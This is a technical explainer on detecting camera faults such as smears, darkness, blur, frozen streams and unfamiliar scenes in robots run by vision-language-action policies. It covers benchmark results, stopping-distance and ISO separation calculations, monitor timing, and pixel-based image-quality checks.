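# Detecting degraded or unfamiliar camera input so that a robot can stop safely

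## What happens when a robot's camera fails and the robot keeps moving

Many robots now run on learned programs that turn camera images directly into movement. Such a robot usually keeps moving when dirt gets on the lens, a lamp fails, the video stream freezes or the scene is unlike anything in the training data. Robot safety engineers use image processing, statistics and machine learning to detect these problems while the robot is working and stop it safely in time.

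Roboticists call the learned program a *policy*. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes it as a deep neural network that learns by imitation to map sensor readings to control targets. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy, built on a large model, that turns images and a written instruction into actions. Three VLAs come up often in research on camera faults: π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, GR00T from Nvidia, and the much smaller SmolVLA. Most of that research uses robot arms, but cars that steer by camera are also vulnerable to these faults, and US regulators have investigated Tesla crashes in glare and fog.

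### From the lens to the motors

Suppose a small robot arm on a table has been told to put a toy cat in a cup. One camera is mounted above the table, pointing down, and another is on the arm's wrist. Halfway through the reach, a greasy glove brushes the overhead lens.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this experiment in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, with a mesh over the lens instead of grease. Their policy, SmolVLA, takes the two images, the joint positions and the instruction, and returns a batch of 50 movement commands, called an *action chunk*. The arm executes the first 25 at a rate of 30 per second before the control program takes new images and runs the policy again. If the smear lands just after a chunk begins, the arm still carries out about 0.8 seconds of movement planned from a clean image, regardless of what the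 camera now shows. The number of these outdated actions varies by policy. In tests where the scene changed mid-task, *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) found a median of two for π0.5 and seven for Cosmos-Policy.

The smeared image then reaches the policy. The first part of the network converts it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the image, with similar images getting nearby lists. The smear changes the numbers but not their count or format, so the rest of the network computes a new chunk from them as usual. A standard policy has no output to indicate that the view is gone, and it returns movements for every array of pixels, including an array of zeros.

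The new chunk can be worse than the old one. In simulation, Lee and colleagues compared the commands that SmolVLA computed from a corrupted image with those it would have computed from a clean image at the same moment. The median distance between them, over 1,000 cases, was 1.294. The unexecuted tail of the previous chunk, planned before the corruption began, was only 0.643 away. (They use that tail to correct the policy and carry on, which is one alternative to stopping.)

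The last stage is the motor controller, which typically checks that a command is physically permissible. In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026), the controller of a WidowX arm clipped oversized steps and kept the joints just inside the firmware's limits. Neither safeguard prevents the arm from reaching smoothly toward the wrong spot.

Even a completely black image, which resembles no training image, does not bring the arm to rest. When Suh and colleagues blacked out the scene camera in simulation from the start of a task, the average translation command of π0.5 fell from 0.76 to 0.58 in the model's own units, and that of GR00T fell from 0.80 to 0.54. The gripper also switched between opening and closing more often than normal. In *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) delivered no frame at all from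 the failed camera, starting 30%, 45% or 60% of the way through a task. When the camera fails, their test discards the rest of the current chunk and immediately runs the policy again, and the policy keeps acting on the remaining inputs. Losing the single wrist camera could harm performance more than losing both cameras that view the scene from the robot's base.

In Lee and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, the unmodified policy put both cats in their cups in 16 of 20 trials with clean images and in 1 of 20 with the mesh on the lens.

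Any stop therefore has to come from outside the policy. Agia's dissertation likewise assumes that reliability in use requires mechanisms around the policy as well as a better policy. The relevant mechanism here is a *runtime monitor*, a separate program that checks the robot while it works and raises an alarm. Its errors are *false alarms*, which interrupt a robot that would have carried on safely, and *missed hazards*, which are dangerous losses of vision for which the alarm comes too late or not at all. Engineers estimate how often each error happens from *rollouts*, which are attempts at a task recorded from start to end.

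### Three conditions that call for different detectors

"The camera has failed" covers three situations, and a monitor built for one can be useless in the others.

In the first, the scene is familiar but the image has lost information through blur, dirt, darkness, glare or blockage, as with the smeared lens. The damage is in the image, so a program can look for it in a single frame.

In the second condition, the image is sharp but the scene is unfamiliar. Such an image is usually called *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, meaning it is unlike those in the policy's training data. Measuring sharpness won't detect it, so the monitor needs some record of what the training images looked like. This condition can be far more harmful than the first. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a policy called w²VLA under both. Sensor noise lowered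 its success rate by 0.5 percentage points, while a changed camera position lowered it by 78.8 points, to 9.8%. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) changed the scene instead, for example by closing a container that had been open in training, so that the robot had to open it first. Six policies that had succeeded in 92% to 99% of normal runs succeeded in only 37% to 46% of runs with changed scenes.

In the third condition, the video stream has frozen or lags behind, so the robot receives sharp but outdated images of a familiar scene. This fault can't be detected from any single frame, only by comparing frames over time or with the robot's own movement. With delayed, frozen or replayed images from one camera, π0.5 fell from 97.2% to 20.5% in *LIBERO-VPro*, and none of the other five policies stayed above 34.5%.

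Frozen images can also leave a robot's movements nearly normal at first and disrupt them later. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of each command with the direction under clean images, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. With the wrist camera frozen from the start, the median was 0.99 or higher for the first second, but between −0.10 and 0.07 from 2.5 to 4 seconds. A monitor of the robot's movements would therefore have little to detect during the period when it would have the most time to act. With the scene camera frozen from the start, at least one joint of the arm that π0.5 controlled exceeded its speed limit in 85.3% of runs, compared with none when the same camera was black. A likely reason is that the frozen image doesn't show the movement the arm has already made, so the policy keeps commanding more of it. These results come from simulation,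 and the WidowX trials did not consistently reproduce a related simulation result, that freezing drives joints toward the ends of their range.

An image can be both degraded and unfamiliar. A badly smeared image, for example, is unlike the training images, so a detector for unfamiliar input may catch it. A frozen frame from the middle of an ordinary run is neither degraded nor unfamiliar, so detectors for those two conditions will miss it.

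### Sudden and gradual onset

These problems also develop at different speeds. A splash or a power cut changes the image from one frame to the next, while dust, condensation and dusk change it over minutes or weeks.

Lee and colleagues' system includes a simple detector that compares the embeddings of consecutive images and reacts to a large change. When corruption began suddenly, 98.9% of the detections on SmolVLA after the onset came at the first corrupted image. They also tried fading the corruption in over eight runs of the policy. This left no clear boundary to detect, and they omitted the detector from that experiment. With the gradual corruption, the unmodified policy succeeded 37.6% of the time, against 71.5% with clean images. A monitor that compares each image only with recent ones may miss slow degradation because its baseline changes along with the images. It also needs a fixed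 reference, such as images taken just after the lens was cleaned.

### What degradation costs current policies

Camera disturbances sharply reduce success rates on average, but the size of the drop can vary widely between models. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven VLAs under disturbances of images, instructions and movements, and measured what share of its undisturbed success rate each model kept. Overall, the models kept between 50% and 65%. Blocking part of the view was the most harmful single disturbance, and the models kept 33% on average. Under motion blur they kept 46% on average, but individual models ranged from 2% to 69%.

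The most detailed figures come from *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests policies on up to 19 kinds of image corruption, none of which they had trained on, at the three highest of five severity levels. The tests mainly use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks grouped into suites of ten. The Spatial suite varies where objects are placed, the Object suite varies which object the robot must fetch, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps. Each success rate is measured over 500 attempts.

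In one column of their results, success on the Spatial suite falls as expected, from 72.2% on clean images to 38.6%, 11.6% and 0.0% as Gaussian blur, an even softening of the whole picture, rises through the three severities. The policy in that column is an experimental variant of StableVLA with one mathematical function in its image adapter swapped for another (softmax for sigmoid). Fu and colleagues built it to show that the swap does harm, and on this suite it is weak even with clean images. On the Object suite, the same variant falls from 96.0% to 93.0%, 82.2% and 20.2%, so the mildest blur lowers success by only three points there but nearly halves it on the Spatial suite.

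The other policies make the picture stranger.

| Policy, under Gaussian blur | Suite | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableVLA, softmax variant | Spatial | 72.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| StableVLA, softmax variant | Object | 96.0% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 20.2% |
| StableVLA | Spatial | 96.2% | 91.6% | 83.0% | 49.4% |
| StableVLA | Object | 98.8% | 84.4% | 45.4% | 2.4% |
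| π0.5 | Spatial | 98.4% | 41.4% | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | Object | 99.4% | 88.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| VLA-Adapter | Spatial | 96.0% | 89.2% | 56.2% | 3.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | Object | 96.8% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At severity 3, π0.5 fails most Spatial tasks and completes most Object tasks. VLA-Adapter, the model from which Fu and colleagues developed StableVLA, does the reverse. The need for sharp images therefore depends on the combination of task and policy, not on the task alone. Some of the gap between suites may come from training, since Fu and colleagues tuned StableVLA's settings separately for each suite. Other corruptions barely affect performance, even though a person would notice them at once. At the highest severity of brightening, StableVLA and π0.5 each succeed in at least 97% of attempts on the Spatial and Object suites.

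Real dirt did less harm than the worst digital corruption. On a two-armed Astribot S1, oil on a lens lowered π0.5's success rate by 10 to 30 percentage points across four tasks, and a plastic cover lowered it by 20 to 40. Digitally added noise lowered it by at least 60. Each task had only ten trials per condition, so a 10-point drop represents one additional failed trial.

### Where a disturbance fades and where it persists

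In *Beyond Task Success*, Lee and Zhang (2026) examined why a large change in the image can leave the result unchanged. They traced ten kinds of degradation through a system whose inner stages are easier to separate than those of a VLA. The system uses a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from a series of actions, and a planner that tries many candidate series and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. On the same 50 drawer-moving tasks, they measured how far each degradation shifted the embedding, in units of the shift over one normal time step; what share of that shift remained in the predicted future; and how far the plan ranked best under clean images dropped in the ranking of 300 candidates.

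Overexposure moved the embedding by 2.22 units, but only 8% of that shift remained in the prediction, and the right plan typically still ranked first. Replacing the newest image with the one before it moved the embedding by only 0.79 units, but 57% of that shift remained in the prediction, and the right plan fell to a median rank of 19. Replacing an older image in the short history moved the embedding by almost the same amount, 0.79 units, but only 4% of that shift remained. A monitor that measured only the change in the embedding would have rated the overexposed image nearly three times as serious as the stale newest image, even though the stale image disrupted planning more.

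Fifty tasks were too few to show how these camera faults affect the success rate. The system completed 60% of the tasks with clean images, 66% in each of the two delayed-image conditions, and 50% with overexposed images, and every confidence interval for a difference from clean included zero. The evidence about the system's inner stages is more useful. Those findings partly held for a second task and a second world model, although the two models differed in which visual fault disrupted them most.

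### Image quality and danger are different quantities

The clearest case comes from Lee and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, in which the operator switched off the room lights partway through. The same policy performed both tasks. Its success at putting the two cats in their cups fell from 16 trials in 20 to 1, but its success at putting a block in a drawer fell only from 10 in 20 to 9.

Task success is only a rough guide to how dangerous a camera failure is. In Suh and colleagues' simulations with the wrist camera failing from the start, π0.5 completed only 21% of tasks with a black image and none with a frozen one. But it displaced other objects in 5% of the black runs and 43% of the frozen ones, and contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for at least five consecutive time steps in none of the black runs and 36% of the frozen ones. Their real WidowX robot completed nine of ten trials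 with the scene camera black, but in two of those nine it touched things it should not have.

A monitor that measures only image sharpness cannot determine whether blur will make the robot fail. Suppose it stops the robot whenever blur reaches Fu and colleagues' severity 3. At that severity, π0.5 still completes 89% of tasks on the Object suite, so most of the monitor's alarms there would probably be false. On the Long suite, π0.5 completes only 11% of tasks, and the same alarm would nearly always interrupt a run that was going to fail.

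## Working out how quickly the robot must notice and stop

After losing its view, a robot can rely only on the last good image. If that image showed 20 cm of free space in front of the gripper, the arm must stop within 20 cm. In general, the distance the robot travels between losing vision and stopping must be shorter than the clear distance shown in the last good image.

Engineers can calculate that distance from three numbers. The robot continues at its speed *v* for a delay *T*, while the camera, the monitor and the controller do their work. It then brakes at a steady rate *a*. The stopping distance *d* is

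*d* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A faster monitor shortens only the first term. Doubling the speed doubles that term and quadruples the second, which is the braking distance.

### Adding up the delay

For example, an arm that is moving a tool at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² has to stop when something smears the camera lens.

| Stage | Time | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and transfer of the image | 30 ms | 1.5 cm |
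| Computation by the monitor | 27 ms | 1.4 cm |
| Persistence rule: five frames at 30 per second | 167 ms | 8.3 cm |
| Transmission of the stop command | 10 ms | 0.5 cm |
| Total delay *T* | 234 ms | 11.7 cm |
| Braking | 250 ms | 6.3 cm |
| Total | 484 ms | 18 cm |

The 30 ms is roughly the delay between sensor and computer that Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues measured for RealSense cameras on a UR7e arm (*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The 27 ms is the average computing time that Pan, Pan and colleagues measured for their monitor (*VLA-Corrector*, 2026).

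A *persistence rule* requires a condition to last for several frames before the monitor raises an alarm, so that one odd frame doesn't stop the robot. If the rule requires five bad frames, the fifth arrives five frame intervals after the last good frame, which is 167 ms at 30 frames per second.

The 10 ms for the stop command is an assumption, and it leaves almost no time for the brakes to react. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) used 80 ms as the reaction time of a UR5 arm's controller. With 80 ms instead of 10 ms, the example arm would travel another 3.5 cm.

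The persistence rule accounts for 71% of the delay. A monitor that ran three times as fast would save 18 ms, or less than 1 cm of movement. Cutting the rule from five frames to two would save 100 ms, or 5 cm, but would cause more false alarms. The delay from the rule also depends on the camera's frame rate, which some cameras lower in dim light so that they can expose each image for longer. At 15 frames per second, five frames take 333 ms, and the arm travels 8.3 cm farther.

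### From clear distance to speed limit

The layout of the workspace often fixes the clear distance, and the engineer then needs to know how fast the arm may move. Solving the formula for speed gives

*v* = √(*a*²*T*² + 2*ad*) − *aT*

With 0.10 m of clearance, the example arm must move no faster than 0.32 m/s. Without the 234 ms delay, the limit would be about twice as high, at 0.63 m/s. A two-frame persistence rule would raise the limit from 0.32 m/s to 0.42 m/s.

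This calculation assumes that the clear space stays clear. A person walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 0.77 m in the 0.484 s that the arm needs to stop from 0.5 m/s. Together they close a gap of 0.95 m. Each extra millisecond before braking starts reduces the separation by 2.1 mm, of which 1.6 mm is due to the person. The five-frame persistence rule alone therefore reduces the separation by 35 cm.

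### What the safety standards require

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set rules based on this arithmetic. ISO 13855 covers where to place safeguards on machinery in general, and its current third edition dates from November 2024 (ISO, 2024). ISO 10218-2 covers industrial robot cells, and its current second edition dates from February 2025. Where the two differ, ISO 10218-2 takes precedence (ISO, 2025).

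ISO 13855 defines a *separation distance*: the minimum distance between the point where a person triggers a safeguard and the hazard, such that the hazard ends before the person reaches it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, sets out the 2024 formula:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

*K* is the person's speed, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm. The standard's *T* includes braking because it runs until the machine is safe, so it corresponds to the example's 484 ms. *D*<sub>DS</sub> allows for how far a hand or body can get past the safeguard before triggering it, and *Z* covers other uncertainties, such as measurement error and weakening brakes. *S* must be at least 100 mm.

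The 2024 edition adds a term for hazards that move. If the machine cannot accelerate before it brakes, this term is the machine's starting speed times *T*, minus the distance by which braking shortens its travel. For the example arm, the term is 0.18 m, the same as the stopping distance above. Adding the person's 0.77 m gives 0.95 m before the supplements.

ISO 10218-2 applies the same idea to *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot slows or stops to keep its distance from people. A mandatory annex covers the separation distance, and the standard has absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share their workspace with people. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, write the calculation for constant braking as

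*S* = *v*<sub>h</sub>(*T*<sub>r</sub> + *T*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub>*T*<sub>r</sub> + *v*<sub>r</sub>²/(2*a*) + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>

The first term is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts (*T*<sub>r</sub>) and brakes (*T*<sub>s</sub>). The next two add up to the robot's stopping distance, and the rest are allowances for intrusion and for errors in the measured positions. In their example, a robot moving at 1 m/s reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 2 m/s², and the allowances total 0.33 m. The required separation is 1.90 m.

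Heat, payload, wear and dirt on the sensors can all change these values after installation. When Yang and colleagues lengthened the reaction time by 60 ms, weakened the braking to 1.2 m/s² and added 0.10 m of uncertainty, the required separation rose to 2.86 m. Weaker braking accounted for 0.70 m of the increase and the slower reaction for 0.156 m. An engineer who tunes the monitor but never remeasures the braking could therefore miss the larger part of the increase.

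This method is harder to apply to walking robots. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the ISO 13855 calculation to a humanoid, using the longest stopping time measured because stopping time depends on the robot's balancing program and where it is in its stride. The humanoid can also walk toward the person, so its speed is added to the person's.

### How far the standards apply to a failed camera

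Both standards time the robot's reaction and braking from the moment a working safeguard detects a person, whereas here the timing starts when a camera stops being useful. If a separate laser scanner is watching for people, it still protects them when the policy's camera is smeared, and the camera monitor mainly protects objects and the load. If the policy's camera is the only sensor, nothing detects an approaching person while the robot reacts and brakes, so the full separation distance must already be there when vision fails.

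The formulas are useful for planning a camera monitor, but using them doesn't certify it. The safeguards listed in ISO 13855 include laser scanners and vision-based protective devices that have their own standards, but not an ordinary camera that feeds a policy. The standard also leaves out running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. ISO 10218 is for workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a household robot near small children is outside the scope of both standards.

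Keeping the full distance can require the robot to move slowly. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tested a conventional speed limit that is derived from the separation rule and assumes the person keeps walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s. With their values (a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 m), an arm 1 m from the person may approach at up to 0.56 m/s. Raising the reaction time to the example's 0.234 s lowers the limit to 0.39 m/s.

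In 15,000 seconds of simulated work, the arm under this limit averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps. Another controller also used the person's measured acceleration and could steer the arm off its path. It completed 994 laps but made excessive evasive movements.

Safety interventions slowed production much less in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), where the system recalculated the protective distance around each part of the arm every 0.1 s. They increased total production time by 11%. Much of the difference between the two results is probably due to how often people came near each robot.

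### How long monitors take to compute

VLA-Corrector checks whether the robot's movements are changing the scene as expected. A small network, with about 40 million parameters, uses an image's embedding and the current action to predict how the embedding will change. If the actual change differs from the prediction by more than a threshold for five consecutive steps, the system discards the rest of the action chunk and calls the policy again, with a correction that steers the new chunk back toward the expected course.

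Pan and colleagues measured an average of 26.96 ms for the full check, including 21 ms to convert the image to an embedding. An ordinary policy call took 232 ms, and one with the correction took 243 ms. A robot that only needs to stop can skip the policy call.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with two parts. A detector estimates the risk of failure from the current image alone, and a predictor estimates the risk that a proposed action chunk would create. The detector took 9.72 ms. The predictor took 81.16 ms, but 67.07 ms of that was the policy call that produced the chunk, so the predictor itself added only about 14 ms.

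Liu and colleagues also timed eight other monitors. In the table, the times for monitors that depend on the policy's output or internal numbers include the time taken to run the policy. The last column converts each time into the distance moved at 0.5 m/s.

| Monitor | What it checks | Policy call included | Time | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP detector | Current image | No | 9.72 ms | 0.5 cm |
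| VLA-Corrector | Predicted and actual change in the image | No | 26.96 ms | 1.3 cm |
| SAFE-MLP | Numbers inside the policy | Yes | 67.00 ms | 3.4 cm |
| LogpZO | Unfamiliarity | Yes | 76.68 ms | 3.8 cm |
| ReAP predictor | Proposed action chunk | Yes | 81.16 ms | 4.1 cm |
| RND | Unfamiliarity | Yes | 82.80 ms | 4.1 cm |
| ACCEL | Uncertainty while the policy generates actions | Yes | 87.98 ms | 4.4 cm |
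| RoboMeter | Task progress over eight frames | No | 109.40 ms | 5.5 cm |
| STAC | Consistency of sampled actions | Yes | 223.92 ms | 11.2 cm |
| FIPER | Unfamiliarity and action uncertainty | Yes | 224.69 ms | 11.2 cm |
| Diff-DAgger | Uncertainty from the policy's training objective | Yes | 775.51 ms | 38.8 cm |

STAC and FIPER are slow because each check needs many alternative action chunks, 32 in this comparison. SAFE-MLP uses numbers that the policy has already computed, and it added no noticeable time to the policy call.

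Small timing differences between papers aren't very informative. Liu and colleagues timed a π0.5 call at 67 ms on an Nvidia A800, while Pan and colleagues, whose main policy is also π0.5, timed an ordinary call at 232 ms on an A100. ReAP's detector took 9.72 ms on a data-center chip, but on the real robot it ran on a desktop graphics card, an RTX 4070. *T* should therefore use the time measured on the robot's own computer.

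A safety calculation also needs the maximum response time rather than the average. ISO 13855 defines response time as a maximum, and according to Pilz, engineers measuring the overall response time of a new machine use the highest of ten measurements. VLA-Corrector's monitor finished within 27.57 ms in 95% of checks, and in 500 checks it never exceeded the 100 ms available for each action. Even so, if the checks are independent, 500 checks without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.6%. At ten checks per second, that rate would mean an average of one miss every 17 seconds. A timeout can cover this case by making the controller stop the robot if no result arrives by the deadline. The engineer then uses the deadline in *T* instead of the average.

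### Running the monitor alongside the policy

A monitor can run in sequence with the robot's control program or in parallel with it. If they run in sequence, the program takes an image, waits for the monitor's result and then sends the next command, so a 27 ms check delays every command by 27 ms. If they run in parallel, the program sends its command while the monitor is still checking the image.

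VLA-Corrector runs in parallel, and its monitor adds only 0.008 ms of waiting to the control loop, so it barely slows the robot's normal work. But an alarm still arrives 27 ms after the image does, so the stopping calculation should use that delay rather than the 0.008 ms.

ReAP's detector also runs in a separate process and checks incoming images without waiting for the policy. In the real-robot tests, Liu and colleagues recorded its alarms but did not let them affect the robot. VLA-Corrector did intervene, but it replanned instead of stopping the robot. The published times therefore cover only computation, and an engineer still has to measure how far the actual arm travels before it stops.

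### Why checking between action chunks can be too slow

Some monitors run only when the policy does. ReAP's predictor is one, since it needs a new action chunk to evaluate. Such a monitor can raise an alarm before the robot carries out the new chunk if the image is already bad when the policy runs. But if the lens gets dirty just after the chunk begins, the monitor doesn't check again until the chunk ends.

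Suppose a robot executes 25 actions at 20 per second between policy calls, and its monitor checks the camera input only at each call. The checks are then 1.25 s apart, and a tool moving at 0.5 m/s can travel 0.63 m before the next one starts. Cutting the monitor's computing time from 81 ms to 10 ms would reduce the tool's movement by less than 4 cm. Running the monitor on every camera frame would cut the wait for the next check from as much as 1.25 s to 33 ms.

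Longer chunks make this worse. Pan and colleagues often executed 50 actions per policy call in simulation. Their real AgileX PiPER arm ran at ten actions per second. At that rate, 50 actions would take 5 s, during which a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 2.5 m. Engineers accept long chunks because they save computation. In the simulated MetaWorld tasks, going from 10 to 50 actions per call cut the average number of π0.5 calls per attempt from 20.4 to 5.2 but lowered the success rate from 64.5% to 48.7%.

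A monitor that runs during the chunk recovers some of that loss. Using VLA-Corrector's monitor only to discard outdated actions raised success on MetaWorld from 48.7% to 60.4%. On the PiPER arm, the full system raised success from 40% to 68.3% in tasks where a person moved the object or the target partway through. These disturbances changed the scene while the camera kept working, so the results support interrupting a chunk early but don't show that the monitor can detect a dirty lens.

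Pan and colleagues also calculated how quickly each approach would replace or stop outdated actions for a robot performing ten actions per second. Renewing the chunk on a fixed schedule, with the same number of policy calls, would replace them after 0.3 to 2.9 s. Their monitor would stop them after about 0.4 s, the time from the first to the fifth of the five consecutive steps, which are 100 ms apart. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 20 cm in that time.

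The stop command has to bypass the chunk as well. If the controller finishes the queued actions before responding to an alarm, the time they take adds to *T*, even when the monitor checks every frame.

### When there is no clear moment of failure

When the image degrades gradually, the delay *T* has no clear starting point. One solution is to measure *T* from the moment the degradation becomes bad enough to make the policy dangerous. Engineers have to find that level by testing each policy and task. The alarm must then come early enough for the robot to stop before the degradation reaches it.

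The necessary margin is the rate at which image quality falls multiplied by the total stopping time, *T* + *v*/*a*. Suppose condensation steadily takes a lens from clear to dangerous in 10 s. During the 0.484 s the example arm takes to stop, quality falls by about 5% of that range, so the alarm threshold must be at least 5% of the range above the danger level. With dust that builds up over weeks, the margin for stopping time is practically zero, and a wrong estimate of the danger level is a much greater risk than a slow monitor.

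VLA-Corrector would probably miss such slow changes because it sets its threshold from the last 15 mismatch scores, which cover only 1.5 s at ten steps per second.

Gradual degradation does give the robot time to slow down before it has to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a way of doing this for approaching people. A laser scanner watches an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot moves at full speed while the warning field is clear, slows in proportion as a person comes closer, and stops when the person enters the protective field. A camera monitor could apply the same rule to an image-quality score *q*, with full speed at or above *q*<sub>1</sub> and standstill at or below *q*<sub>0</sub>:

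speed = full speed × (*q* − *q*<sub>0</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>0</sub>)

At half speed, 0.25 m/s, the example arm stops within 7.4 cm instead of 18 cm. If 18 cm is still clear, the permissible delay rises from 0.234 s to 0.66 s, which is long enough for a persistence rule of 17 frames instead of five. The monitor can then gather more evidence before stopping the arm. Slowing down helps less when someone is approaching, because the person keeps walking at the same speed. With the original delay of 0.234 s, halving the arm's speed reduces the required separation only from 0.95 m to 0.65 m, before any allowances.

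## Checking the image for blur, darkness, blockage and frozen frames

The image-quality score *q* that sets the robot's speed can be computed with simple arithmetic on the pixels. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) combines several brightness and contrast checks in one program for surveillance cameras. On an ordinary processor, the program took 0.79 ms for an image of 1,280 × 720 pixels. A tool moving at 0.5 m/s travels less than half a millimeter in that time, so no check needs to be left out to save computing time. But each check detects only certain faults, and several also flag good images.

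### Darkness and glare

Each pixel of a grayscale image usually has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). When a lamp fails, the mean of these values falls, so the robot can detect darkness by checking whether the mean is below a set limit.

Glare affects the mean brightness much less. If the mean is 100 and a reflection drives a tenth of the pixels to 255, the mean rises by only about 16, which a change in the weather outside the window could also cause. The reflection erases any detail in those pixels, because 255 is the top of the scale. But the share of *clipped* pixels, those at or near 0 or 255, would rise from almost nothing to 10%. If a lamp is always in view, the limit has to allow for the pixels it clips.

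Automatic exposure can prevent both checks from detecting darkness. As the light fades, the camera exposes each image for longer and amplifies the signal, which keeps the mean brightness steady while motion blur and noise increase. A darkness check should therefore also use the exposure time and amplification that the camera reports.

### Blur

Brightness changes abruptly at a sharp edge and gradually at a blurred one. The *second difference* measures how abrupt the change is. It equals the sum of the values of a pixel's two neighbors minus twice the pixel's own value.

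Take four pixels across a sharp edge, with values 0, 0, 255, 255. The second difference is 0 + 255 − 0 = 255 at the second pixel and 0 + 255 − 510 = −255 at the third. Blur might smear the edge into 0, 85, 170, 255. The results are then 0 + 170 − 170 = 0 and 85 + 255 − 340 = 0. (If the image is flat on either side, the smeared edge still gives 85 and −85 where the slope begins and ends.)

The *Laplacian* extends this to two dimensions. The version in *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) adds the brightness *I* of all four neighbors and subtracts four times that of the pixel itself:

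*L* = *I*<sub>left</sub> + *I*<sub>right</sub> + *I*<sub>above</sub> + *I*<sub>below</sub> − 4*I*<sub>center</sub>

Sharp edges produce large positive and negative values, so the variance of the Laplacian over the whole image is high. Blur lowers it.

A plain wall in perfect focus also lowers the Laplacian sharpness score. If every pixel is 120, the Laplacian is 0 everywhere, as it is in a completely blurred image. In normal work, a wrist camera's score can drop as the gripper descends toward a bare tabletop and the smooth surface fills the picture, although nothing is wrong with the lens.

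Noise causes the opposite error and can make a dim, grainy image score as sharper than a clean one. Random noise with a standard deviation of *σ* in each pixel adds 20*σ*² to the variance of the Laplacian, or 500 when *σ* = 5, because the squares of the five weights in the formula add up to 20.

*LOVON* (2025) uses this score on a legged robot, whose steps shake the camera. If the variance falls below a threshold set by experiment, the program replaces the blurred image with the last clear one. This works for a brief shake, but if grease blurs the lens permanently, the robot keeps receiving the same old image, as if the camera had frozen. Such a filter needs a limit on how many images in a row it may replace.

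A trained network can separate blur from plain surfaces better than a single number can. In *Edges Before Embeddings*, Tran Thanh (2026) trained a small network to classify images as sharp or blurred, giving it the size of the Laplacian at each pixel as well as the colors. The extra input raised the network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed blur and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, from 0.963 to 0.975. One pass takes about 7 ms on one processor core.

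Image size mattered much more. Increasing the width from 128 to 384 pixels raised the score by about 13 points out of 100. A blur check should therefore use the camera's full-resolution image rather than the shrunken copy made for the policy. Tran Thanh's images all came from one collection of motion-blurred images, so the results may not hold for blur caused by grease or an out-of-focus lens. The scores also exclude images that the network classified as "uncertain" because its confidence was below 0.60.

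### Blockage and fog

An object over part of the lens usually replaces a detailed area of the image with a nearly uniform one. A program can detect this by dividing the image into tiles and measuring the contrast in each, for example as the standard deviation of the pixel values. A single contrast measurement for the whole image can miss a partial blockage. A hand over the left half of the lens lowers the contrast in the tiles on the left, while fog lowers it in most tiles.

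Ma and colleagues' program uses measurements of the whole image, with extra conditions to limit false alarms. It measures contrast as the mean difference between neighboring pixels, and keeps the average brightness and contrast of the last 12 clean images as a reference. It reports a covered lens if contrast falls below 45% of the reference, mean brightness shifts by 20 to 45 levels, and the new mean is between 60 and 120. It then compares a coarse grid of brightness samples with the reference. If brightness has changed nearly everywhere but the pattern of the scene remains, the program treats this as a lighting change and cancels the alarm.

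These conditions miss many failures. An out-of-focus lens, or a gray glove covering the lens and about as bright as the scene behind it, reduces contrast without changing the mean brightness, so neither triggers an alarm.

In a test with artificial faults that suited its conditions, the program detected 94% of covers and raised an alarm in 4% of clean sequences. A simpler check, which measured how much each image differed from a clean one, detected 99% of covers but raised an alarm in 31% of clean sequences and after every change of lighting.

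The program did much worse on UHCTD, a public collection of surveillance video with 576 artificially added faults. It detected six of the nine covers within its design limits, a recall of 0.667, but only six of the 382 faults outside those limits, a recall of 0.016. The 0.667 is based on only nine faults, and it is generous because Ma and colleagues counted a fault as within the limits if at least one of its first 300 frames met the program's own alarm conditions. Recall was 0.409 for all 22 faults within the limits, which also include defocused and moved cameras. Overall, the program detected eight of the collection's 192 covers and raised alarms on 4% to 5% of normal frames.

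There were no false alarms in 9.09 hours of other surveillance video without faults, but the true rate could still be as high as one every three hours. The result is also weak evidence of how the check would perform on a wrist camera, whose view changes constantly, so an average of the last 12 images may predict the next one poorly.

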